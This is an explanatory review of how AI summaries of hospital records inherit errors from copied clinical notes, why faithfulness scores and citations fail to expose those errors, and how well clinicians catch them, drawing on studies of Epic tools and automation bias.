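The two reader models with the most accurate summaries repeated the most overcalls, and the least accurate one repeated the fewest. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is plausible because a model that picks up more of the record's details will also pick up more of its errors. The difference between related and unrelated diagnoses was not statistically significant for the main reader model.

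The readers followed their instructions to keep the record's own degree of certainty and almost never turned a possibility into a confirmed diagnosis. Their summaries were faithful to a misleading record, and the usual quality scores barely changed.

The main reader seemed more likely to repeat longer insertions. When Nemotron rather than Qwen wrote the overcalls, the reader repeated only 10.2% of related overcalls and 8.3% of unrelated ones. Nemotron typically added 5 or 6 words, while Qwen added 16. Among insertions of 7 to 12 words, the repetition rates for the two models were nearly equal.

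A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which record had the insertion. The clinician agreed with the automated scoring of propagation in 22 pairs, but judged only 14 of the 24 insertions to be true overcalls. Most of the others were reasonable possibilities given the record. Liu and colleagues had searched each record for a diagnosis's official name and listed synonyms, so their search could miss a condition that the doctors had described in other words.

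The published rates therefore include many insertions that weren't really errors. The rates aren't necessarily too high, because true overcalls reappeared at least as often as the other insertions in the clinician's sample. Seven of the 14 true overcalls reappeared, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. That proportion isn't an estimate of how often overcalls spread, since Liu and colleagues chose half the pairs because the diagnosis had reappeared.

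The experiment also can't measure how often AI tools write overcalls, because Liu and colleagues inserted every one on purpose. About 95% of Qwen's overcalls used the official title of the diagnosis word for word, which clinicians rarely do. The readers were all models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and the strongest commercial models might behave differently.

### What live records haven't shown

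Liu and colleagues' AI summaries drew only on the original notes, whereas a real record could accumulate summaries of summaries. If each of five later summaries had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating an overcall, the chance that at least one would repeat it would be $1 - 0.754^5$, or about 76%. The true figure could be lower because models may consistently ignore some overcalls, or higher because each repetition gives the next model another mention to read.

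AI scribes may also reduce some of the copying that causes trouble now. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 315,242 notes from 14 US emergency departments. Clinicians had used a scribe for 8.6% of the notes. Of these, 9.4% contained copied text, compared with 18.3% of the others. Clinicians chose when to use the scribe, so differences between the patients or clinicians in the two groups may explain part of the gap. The study didn't check whether either kind of note was accurate.

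None of these studies followed an error from a real consultation through a signed AI note into a later AI summary, so it is unknown how many scribe errors clinicians miss in review, how many of those reach another model, and how many affect a patient's care. Sorin and Klang call for studies that trace errors through every stage. Such a study could start with the emergency departments' records, which already identify the notes that involved a scribe. Researchers would also need recordings of the consultations, because the note alone doesn't show what the scribe left out.

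## Can faithfulness scores and citations reveal an inherited error?

Developers rely heavily on faithfulness scores because checking thousands of summaries by hand takes too long. The common scores work in different ways, but each compares the AI summary with a text that is assumed to be correct, either the source documents or a summary that a person wrote from them.

### How the scores work

The oldest scores, of which ROUGE is the best-known family, count the words that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. Suppose a clinician who has read only the heparin notes writes the reference "Heparin continues for clot prevention." A model that produces the same sentence scores 100%. A model that has seen the drug log and writes "Heparin stopped on day 3" shares one word in five and scores 20%.

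Overlap is a crude measure even with a correct reference. "Heparin continued on day 3 after bleeding" shares six of its seven words with "Heparin stopped on day 3 after bleeding". BERTScore, a later method, compares embeddings instead of exact words, so synonyms count as matches. It still measures resemblance to another text.

Entailment scores usually compare the summary with the source directly. An entailment model estimates whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. SummaC, a score of this kind, tests each summary sentence against each source sentence and combines the results. In a simple version, a claim $c$ gets the score of whichever sentence $d$ in the source $D$ supports it best:

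$$\text{score}(c) = \max_{d \in D} P(d \models c)$$

If "Continue heparin" supports "Heparin continues" with a probability of 0.95, the claim scores 0.95. Adding the drug log to the source doesn't change the score, because the formula keeps the highest value and ignores any sentence that contradicts the claim.

A long sentence can be partly right, so many checkers first split a summary into single claims. "The patient had surgery on Monday and takes heparin" becomes two claims, and the score is the share of claims that the source supports. An entailment model or an LLM judge can check each claim. An LLM judge can also rate a whole summary at once, and it might detect that the log contradicts the notes, but only if its input includes the log and its instructions cover documents that disagree.

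### Seven false claims and a score of 98%

Suppose a summary contains 100 claims. The source supports 98 of them, and the other two are false. Suppose also that 5% of the supported claims repeat an error in the source. The number of false claims is then

$$2 + 0.05 \times 98 = 6.9$$

or about seven, while faithfulness is 98%. Most of the false claims are inherited, and the score counts all of those as successes. The 5% is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since about 6% of the important points that doctors wrote down on the filmed ward rounds were wrong.

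The score would still be 98% whether the source had no errors and only two claims were false, or a fifth of the supported claims repeated a source error and about 22 claims were false in total. So the score doesn't measure how many errors the summary inherited.

It can also rank summaries in the wrong order:

| Summary | Faithfulness | False claims per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the source's errors and adds two hallucinations | 98% | About 7 |
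| Repeats the source's errors and adds nothing | 100% | 5 |
| Corrects the source's errors from other records, but adds two hallucinations | 93% | 2 |

The second summary is better than the first, so reducing hallucination is worthwhile. But a developer who chose by faithfulness would prefer the second to the third, even though the third has fewer false claims. Real scores can be just as insensitive to errors in the source records. When Liu and colleagues planted unsupported diagnoses in hospital notes, the usual quality scores of the resulting summaries barely changed.

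### Metrics that favoured copied text

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human judgements, which is called meta-evaluation. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) describe an early meta-evaluation for hospital summaries in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*. They trained a model on records from a New York hospital and had it summarise the stays of 29 patients with HIV. Six clinicians then checked the diagnoses, drugs and actions in the summaries against all 703 notes from those stays. They found mistakes in 18% of these items. Most often, the item was in the notes but the summary got its details wrong.

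Adams and colleagues compared these ratings with several automatic metrics, sentence by sentence. The best existing metric had a correlation of 0.54 with the clinicians' ratings, and the best combination of metrics reached 0.58. A simpler statistic, the share of a sentence's words that also appear in the source, reached 0.46, about the same as an entailment metric. The metrics that agreed best with the clinicians also tended to track copying most closely.

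Copying was a decent sign of accuracy because the model made many of its mistakes when it combined facts from different places. In one summary, it attributed a result to the wrong catheter. On the sentences with the least copying, scores from the ordinary version of the best metric had a correlation of only 0.30 with the clinicians' judgments, while versions trained on clinical text reached 0.42 and 0.43.

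A metric that favours copying gives its highest scores to copied text, even when that text is wrong. One summary contained the line "Rest - as per assessment", which the model had copied word for word from an earlier note. A clinician marked it as a critical error because the patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge. The line matched its source exactly, and only a reader with the later notes and some medical knowledge could see that it no longer applied.

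The metrics agreed best with clinicians overall when they received only the few source sentences most similar to the claim. With the whole source, results were erratic, and one metric's correlation fell to −0.17. But the narrower set-up is poor at catching inherited errors. Adams and colleagues warn that matching an outdated laboratory value to the one sentence that contains it gives false reassurance, and that a checker needs the full sequence of results. For the claim "Heparin continues", the most similar source sentences are the copied lines. A metric can do well on average over 245 sentences and still fail on the few that depend on an outdated source.

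The study is small and covers one model of an outdated type. Its warning about errors in the source notes still applies because newer checkers also compare summaries against those notes.

### Checking each claim against the whole record

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a checker that searches a patient's notes for evidence about each claim. It works in four steps:

1. **Split the summary.** A model breaks the summary into sentences or single claims.
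2. **Split the record.** The same model does this to all of the patient's notes and stores the pieces, which the paper calls "facts", with their dates and authors.
3. **Find the evidence.** For each claim, a search returns up to 50 of the most relevant facts.
4. **Judge.** The model decides whether those facts support the claim, fail to support it, or don't address it.

The researchers tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by a model and some by the patients' own doctors. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, and the majority label was treated as correct. On model-written summaries, VeriFact matched the majority label for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Any two clinicians agreed on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims.

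Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact probably checks facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact. They compared VeriFact with the clinicians' majority label, and the clinicians with each other. A majority label is easier to match than another individual, who also makes mistakes. Two clinicians who each matched the majority 94% of the time, with independent mistakes, would agree with each other only about 89% of the time. So the clinicians were probably better than VeriFact on single claims and about as good on sentences.

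VeriFact is useful for catching a model's own mistakes. In one example, a summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. VeriFact rejected the claim because it found nursing notes recording that doctors had intubated the patient for a procedure.

The paper's method does not protect against errors in the notes. The paper describes the stored statements as "known truths about the patient", but its limitations section states that the record can contain misdiagnoses and outdated pasted text. Even if a later note corrects an error, the search can return the old note as evidence.

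Several features of VeriFact's design would make the heparin error look well supported. A search returning 50 facts could include all five copies of the line. When VeriFact accepted that a patient had lung disease, it cited "multiple entries" from nurses and doctors without checking whether any had been copied from another. The facts were dated, but presenting them chronologically gave no better results than ranking them by relevance, and the researchers suspect that the judge made little use of timing.

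The splitting step may add to the problem. An instruction is neither true nor false, so a checker can't verify it, and the researchers found that their model tended to rephrase instructions as statements. "Continue heparin" could therefore enter the database as "The patient continues heparin" before checking began.

A checker like this can also reject true statements. The doctors who wrote the original summaries could draw on bedside conversations and notes from other wards that VeriFact didn't have. Its agreement with the clinicians' labels was about 79% on these summaries, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. If a doctor who was there when the heparin was stopped corrected a model's draft, VeriFact would probably mark the correction as unsupported.

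A checker that uses fixed rules instead of a language model also judges the summary against the record. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that compares single statements from a summary with single statements from the record, using tests for negation, numbers, dates and similarity of meaning. On 3,786 statements, the program had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. Its decisions are easier to inspect than a language model's, and the same input always gives the same result. But because it compares statements one to one, it would match "Heparin continues" with one of the copied lines and accept it.

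### Human labels have the same blind spot

Metrics inherit the weaknesses of the human labels that researchers test them against. In the VeriFact study, clinicians mostly agreed when they accepted a statement, but among statements that at least one clinician marked as not supported, agreement was only 31% to 34%. If this is an average over pairs of clinicians, it matches what happens when only one of three clinicians objects, since one pair in three then agrees. A majority vote overrules that clinician, even if they found a note that contradicts the statement.

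Labels for whole summaries have another weakness, because people seem to accept a summary that is mostly right. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if every sentence is. *Averaging Bias* tested whether people apply this rule, using four collections of human-labelled summaries, mostly of news. Five models scored each sentence separately. For all five models, the human labels in two of the collections followed the average sentence score more closely than the lowest. In the other two collections, this was true for three of the five models.

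Up to 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected, though in one collection it was only 2%. A reviewer checked 78 of the rejected sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. A metric can therefore correlate highly with human labels by being as lenient as the labellers. Stricter labelling would fix this, but it wouldn't expose inherited errors, because labellers compare the summary with the source that contains them.

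Asking doctors whether a summary is true may not reveal an error inherited from the notes. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a nine-item form for rating AI summaries of patient notes. Its "Accurate" item requires the summary to be "true and free of incorrect information". But the raters had only the notes, so they could check only whether the summary matched them and was medically plausible.

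The older form it is based on had a separate "Up-to-Date" item. Croxford and colleagues dropped that item because they thought other items covered it, and they list it under "Organized". But "Organized" is defined by whether the structure helps a reader understand the patient's clinical course, which a neatly organised but outdated summary could do.

The seven physicians who tested the form gave consistent ratings, with a reliability of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers had told the models to put mistakes into many of the summaries, and the resulting wide range in quality made consistency easier to achieve. Seven physicians who read the same five heparin notes would also agree that the patient was on heparin, even if the notes were wrong.

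A summary can be tested without comparing it to its source by using it for a task with a separate answer. In *DistillNote*, Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) generated more than 192,000 summaries of hospital admission notes and trained models to predict from them which patients had heart failure. An LLM judge rated the shortest summaries the most factual, but they gave the worst predictions. Models using them ranked a patient with heart failure above one without it 90% of the time on average, compared with 93% for the longest summaries and 94% for the full notes.

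The most likely reason is that a short summary has less room for mistakes but also leaves out useful details. The difference is modest, and one of the three models accounts for much of it. The task also tests whether information is lost, not whether it is false, so it wouldn't reveal the heparin error. But it does show that an LLM judge can give the less useful summary a higher factuality rating.

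### Citation precision and recall

A citation should let a reader check a claim without trusting the model. Researchers usually count a claim as attributable to a source if a reader could truthfully put "according to the source" before it. For example, "According to the day 6 note, heparin continues" passes that test.

Two scores measure the quality of citations:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations support}}{\text{statements that need a citation}}$$

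$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose a summary makes four statements that need a citation:

| Statement | Citation | Supported by the citation? |
|---|---|---|
| Heparin continues | Day 6 note | Yes |
| The patient had surgery on Monday | Day 2 note | Yes |
| The wound is clean | Day 4 note, which doesn't mention the wound | No |
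| The patient is allergic to penicillin | None | No |

Recall is two out of four, or 50%, and precision is two out of three, or 67%. If the model cited all five notes for the heparin claim, precision would rise to six out of seven, or 86%, because the extra citations would all be correct, even though they all lead to the same mistake.

An LLM judge usually decides what counts as support, and its instructions can be lenient. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, gives a factual statement zero for recall if it needs a citation and has none. For precision, it accepts a citation if the passage supports some of the statement's key points, and rejects it if the two are almost unrelated. The drug log is related to "Heparin continues", so a judge might accept it as a citation for that claim even though the log refutes it.

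Recent measurements of citation quality vary a lot. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two tests of agents that search the web and write long reports, each with 100 tasks. In the first, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the second, which used requests from real users of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

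The difficulty comes partly from these systems passing information from one agent to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares this to a game of telephone, in which both the content and its citations can change each time an agent condenses them. Fixing the steps where the errors arose raised recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7 points in three open-source systems.

### Citations in news answers

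*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test of how AI assistants cite news, run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of four assistants. They found a significant problem with sourcing in 31% of the answers and with accuracy in 20%.

| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing problem (%) |
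|---|---|
| Gemini | 72 |
| ChatGPT | 24 |
| Copilot | 15 |
| Perplexity | 15 |

A sourcing problem could be a claim that the cited page didn't support, a source the journalist couldn't verify, or no source at all. Overall, 45% of answers had a significant problem of some kind. According to the headline of the press release, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time. That overstates the result, because the figure includes answers whose main fault was a missing link or too little context.

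The study rated accuracy separately from sourcing, which most citation scores don't do. Journalists who follow a story can often tell that a claim is wrong even if a page supports it. But broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The questions also included a request that the assistants use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users rarely make.

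The answers date from May and June 2025, and the assistants had already been improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% since its earlier study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026. By then, 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% the year before.

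When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a Wikipedia page, without linking to it, for a claim about his appeal to extremist groups. The Wikipedia page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in Le Monde. A reader who followed these citations couldn't find out who had first made the claim or on what evidence.

A model can also cite a source without saying that a claim is someone's opinion. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok. Of 40 answers, 12 contained a hallucination. The models presented opinions as facts more often than they invented names or numbers, which was rare. For example, a senator's view of TikTok's dangers was stated as undisputed.

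NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, had hallucinations in 2 of 15 answers (13%), compared with 40% for each of the other two tools. The sample is small, and one person judged all the answers. Hagar and colleagues found that NotebookLM also sometimes left out who had made a claim. A reader can find out by opening the cited document, but has little reason to if the claim looks like an established fact.

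### A citation the model didn't use

A citation can support a claim even if the model didn't rely on it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It writes the answer from memory, then looks for a document that mentions Berlin and cites it, which they call *post-rationalisation*. The same process produces a correct citation if the document states that Berlin is the capital, and a wrong one if the document is about Berlin's nightlife.

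Wallat and colleagues estimate that models post-rationalise up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the Wallat team's test with better controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A model first answered a question from five passages, with a citation after each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of an answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, and asked the question again.

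In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

This happened for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the model never cited those passages for those statements. In a second version of the test, the words went into a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage again in 79% to 90% of cases, but it did so in 100% of cases when nothing had changed, so the high rate doesn't show that the added words attracted the citations.

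Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' rates were similar, and one agent's were slightly higher. The test could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so training for correct answers didn't greatly improve the citations.

The test measures how often a few matching words can draw a citation away from the right passage, which is a little different from the researchers' conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful to its source. The original citation to the Ledger article may have been genuine. The model also had only 7 billion parameters, and larger models may make this mistake less often.

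The distinction affects how a hospital can fix a mistake. If the model took "Heparin continues" from the day 6 note, correcting the note should correct the next summary. If the model wrote the sentence because patients usually receive heparin after surgery, and only then found a note to cite, the sentence could reappear after the correction. Repeated lines also give a model many matching words to cite, so it might cite a note that heparin continues even if it learned from the log that heparin had stopped.

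### From the copy to the first observation

Suppose all 98 supported claims in the 100-claim summary had correct citations. A doctor who checked every citation would find that each one matched its claim, but about five of the claims would still be false. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer can come with a correct citation to a document containing false information.

For a copied note, a citation confirms only that the copy exists. To learn more, the doctor needs the statement's provenance:

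| Question | Citation to the day 6 note | Trace to the first record |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the statement? | The doctor who signed on day 6 | The doctor who wrote the plan on day 2 |
| When? | Day 6 | Day 2 |
| How many times did someone record it independently? | Unclear, since five notes agree | Once |
| What was it based on? | Unclear | A treatment plan, not an observation of a dose |

The trace doesn't prove that heparin stopped. But a doctor who learns that the claim rests on a four-day-old plan has good reason to check the drug log, which five matching notes would not have given her.

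Tracing would also have helped in the real cases of the heparin that nobody ordered and the misread "PE". In both, the chain ended without an observation to support the claim, and finding that out is more informative than finding another correct citation.

Hospitals already keep the copying logs that TRACE uses, which contain some of the information needed to trace a line to its source. The logs don't show when someone retyped a line or when it came from another hospital in a scanned letter. Tracing can also lead to a first record that is itself wrong, as some of the notes from the filmed ward rounds were.

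Finding the first record isn't enough if something changed afterwards. The order to stop heparin came after the day 2 plan, so a tool that only worked backwards from day 6 could miss it. The tool would also need to search forward from day 2 for anything that contradicted the plan.

*Where Did That Come From?* (Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of attribution that could display such evidence. Ordinary attribution links a claim only to sentences that support it. This form also links the claim to sentences that contradict it, nearly match it, or appear where a reader would expect to find it. For "Heparin continues", such a tool could show the copied line next to the stop order, if its input included both.

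Ernst and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of interviews and meetings. Links chosen by human annotators cut the time people needed to check summaries of long documents by 30%. Models were worse at finding the links, and the best one tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an F1 score of 0.61. Part of the shortfall reflects disagreement about how many sentences to include, since the annotators' choices overlapped by only 47%. The study didn't cover medical records, where the contradicting entry may be a table row that doesn't mention the note.

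## How do hospital summary tools perform, and do clinicians catch the errors?

Hospitals expect a clinician to check an AI summary before relying on it or signing it. Clinicians now have a great many summaries to check. Epic reported that its summary feature, Art Insights, was used more than 16 million times a month as of February 2026. Galen Growth, which quotes the figure, notes that it is unaudited.

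According to Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), monthly use had nearly tripled since November 2025. By the end of 2025, about half of US acute-care hospitals outside the federal system were using generative AI built into their record software. Idem Labs sells audits of such tools, so it has an interest in stressing how little testing they get. But its explanation for the growth is plausible. Vendors include the features in existing contracts, and a hospital can switch one on without the review it would give a new purchase.

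### What reviewers compared the summaries with

In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues released an evaluation of Epic's inpatient summary tool at a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results. The researchers collected 706 summaries and built an automated detector that split each one into single claims. In the 671 summaries not used to develop or validate the detector, it marked 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations, or about seven of the about 60 claims in an average summary.

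The detector also makes mistakes. Bodanki and colleagues validated it on only five summaries, where its labels differed from physicians' on 9 of 295 claims. If it erred at the same rate elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be nearer 9% if all nine errors were false alarms, or nearer 15% if all nine were missed hallucinations.

The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. About half the text in hospital notes repeats something already in the record, but that can account for only part of the 94% the tool left out. The tool was also inconsistent. Of 385 pairs of summaries in which one was a regenerated version of the other, only 37.9% had the same meaning, so two doctors who open the same patient's record could read different accounts of it.

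Yesil Science doesn't specify what the detector checked the claims against. Such detectors normally use the patient's record, and if this one did, the 12% excludes errors copied from that record.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared two summaries of each of 100 stays at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. An Epic tool drafted one, and the patient's own doctors wrote the other. Ten residents, who didn't know which was which, spent ten minutes reading each patient's record and three minutes improving each summary. Eight attending physicians, who also didn't know, then spent ten minutes with the record and compared the edited versions.

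The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. The attending physicians found the edited AI versions more complete but more likely to contain false statements. They judged the doctors' version more accurate in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI version more accurate in 19, and found no difference in the other 129. Most of the differences were slight.

Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were closer to the hospital's quality standard. But it could also mean that residents overlooked mistakes. In their commentary *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too little time to detect subtle errors.

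The attending physicians could have spotted an inherited error if they had thought to check the rest of the electronic record within the ten minutes, since it usually contains drug orders and test results as well as notes. They mostly noticed awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The tool ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could read so little text at once that the tool had to work from summaries of summaries. Small and colleagues say newer models don't need this workaround, and Epic has since added citations to the drafts.

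Reviewers who know the patient have an advantage that neither group had. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, a tool based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a summary of each patient's stay every night and emailed it to the attending physician. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the 11 physicians used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges. They gave safety feedback on 100 drafts and rated 88 as having no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided it posed no risk.

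The physicians reported omissions in 25 of the drafts, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. Many of the omitted events happened after the tool wrote its overnight draft, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Other omissions were laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. For the same reason, a tool like this couldn't have used a drug log stored outside the notes to correct "continue heparin".

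A physician who had stopped the heparin might remember doing so and correct the draft. But these physicians had probably written or signed many of the notes that the draft summarized. Someone who pasted "continue heparin" on day 5 without noticing the error may well approve the same line in a summary. The published categories also don't separate inaccuracies the model introduced from those already in the notes.

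The 88% can't be taken as an estimate for all the drafts, because the physicians commented on 40% of those they used and only 7% of those they didn't, and they may have left the worst drafts unused. Even so, hallucinations in 2 of 100 drafts at Stanford is far below the roughly seven flagged claims per summary in the seven-hospital study. The tools and definitions differed, and the Stanford physicians counted inaccuracies separately from hallucinations. The gap may also be partly due to how errors were found, since a program checks every claim while a busy doctor reports only what she notices.

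Doctors typically find an error by comparing the summary with the patient's notes, as an earlier test at the University of California, San Diego shows. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries by another Epic tool. One physician noticed that a summary misstated how badly a patient's heart valve had narrowed, because it disagreed with the cardiologist's note. If the note had been wrong and the summary had repeated the error, the same comparison would have made the summary look correct.

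The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other errors only 5 times. Kahl and colleagues consider omissions harder to detect, so the true number may be higher. This version of the tool ran on the original GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output. One physician complained that it had covered just two notes. Some physicians gave summaries a positive overall rating but described faults in their comments, so a hospital that collects only ratings would miss some of the errors its doctors find.

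### AI drafts compared with doctors' own summaries

Doctors' own summaries also have faults, and in some blinded comparisons the AI summaries were better. Imperial College London describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays, half with a summary drafted by GPT-4o-mini and half with the clinician's original. Twelve doctors, who weren't told who had written each summary, judged whether it was fit to sign. With only minor changes, they approved 92% of the AI summaries and 70% of the clinicians'.

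Results from emergency departments are mixed. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers rated one-line AI summaries more accurate, complete and useful than those by physicians. JUCM reports a South Korean study in which six physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases and also edited AI drafts for the same cases. The edited drafts scored higher than the physicians' own notes. Physicians did better in an older test, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*.

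*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Eight clinicians rated them, including for completeness, without knowing which were AI-generated. The two clinicians reviewing each case both trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.

| Type of text | Completeness, AI | Completeness, physicians | Correctness, AI | Correctness, physicians |
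|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean emergency discharge notes (AI drafts edited by physicians) | 4.23 | 4.03 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Dutch discharge summaries (unedited AI) | 4.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Emergency handoff notes (unedited AI) | 4.00 | 4.16 | 4.52 | 4.90 |

All scores are out of 5, and the Dutch ones are medians. The Korean physicians wrote their own notes first and then edited AI drafts for the same cases, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. The drafts scored higher for completeness before the physicians edited them (4.34), so the physicians probably removed some details that the reviewers valued.

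AI drafts are therefore sometimes more complete than what doctors write. This matters because doctors' notes leave out important facts more often than they misstate them. A draft that recovers a forgotten diagnosis from an old note could prevent harm, though it can't recover something that nobody wrote down.

But a fuller summary can also repeat more of the notes' errors, and reviewers who relied on the notes wouldn't mark it down for those errors. So these scores could favour AI drafts even if the drafts copied more errors from the notes than the doctors' versions did.

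### Errors that survive a doctor's review

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department that measured which of an AI model's errors doctors caught. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents either assembled from a standard template or drafted by the model and edited by a clinician. The final analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

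Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of its 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations (27%). The errors seem to have been the model's own rather than planted by the researchers. With only 22 errors of each type, the percentages are imprecise. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

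One likely reason is that an unsupported addition has no counterpart in the notes, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation does. If a model misread "PE" as clinicians did in the case described earlier, a doctor who checked the note would see the letters "PE", which fit the mistake. This isn't an inherited error, because the note was right, but it creates the same difficulty for the doctor, since the note appears to support the false claim.

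The errors that remained caused little measurable harm. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final medical records as having serious consequences, and families in both groups understood their documents equally well. The trial took place at one hospital and covered emergency visits, which produce far less text than a long admission.

Hospitals often count how much of a draft doctors change, but Yesil argues that a high count doesn't show that they corrected the errors. In this trial, clinicians edited 83% of the drafts and still missed most of the wrong abbreviations. Yesil concludes that to learn what reviewers overlook, a hospital has to search the signed documents for errors that were already in the drafts.

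### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, links this bias to the hospital's finding that AI drafts contained more inaccuracies than doctors' summaries after both were edited.

The clearest measurement of whether clinicians catch AI errors concerns images rather than text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image, supposedly from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

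| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right (%) | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even very experienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly less than half the time when the suggested rating was wrong. The figures don't transfer directly to hospital summaries, because a mammogram rating is a single judgement about an image, while a summary contains dozens of claims that a doctor can look up. The review's suggestion that fluent, confident prose strengthens the bias is plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

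Doctors can still miss errors when the tools become more accurate, because a doctor who has read many good summaries is less likely to check the next one. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that advises doctors on prescriptions, cites evidence that people become more prone to automation bias when a system is highly accurate. A more accurate summariser can still be safer overall, because it makes fewer errors.

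Researchers have tried to reduce automation bias by warning users about it, exposing them to the system's failures and prompting them to verify its advice, all with little success. People who check more make fewer of these errors, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also cites experiments in which participants followed wrong advice after opening information that was enough to show it was wrong. A doctor could open the drug log, see no heparin after day 3, and still leave "Heparin continues" in the summary.

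In the seven-hospital study, 97.8% of clinicians surveyed found Epic's tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. The second figure seems high for a tool with about seven flagged claims per summary, though Yesil Science treats it as a sign of mistrust.

### When opening the chart confirms the error

Checking a summary against the notes works well for catching invented claims. If a summary says that warfarin replaced heparin on day 5, a doctor who opens the notes finds no mention of warfarin and becomes suspicious. But if the summary wrongly says "Heparin continues" because the notes do, she finds the same words in the notes for days 5 and 6, and the check the hospital asks her to do makes her more confident in the error.

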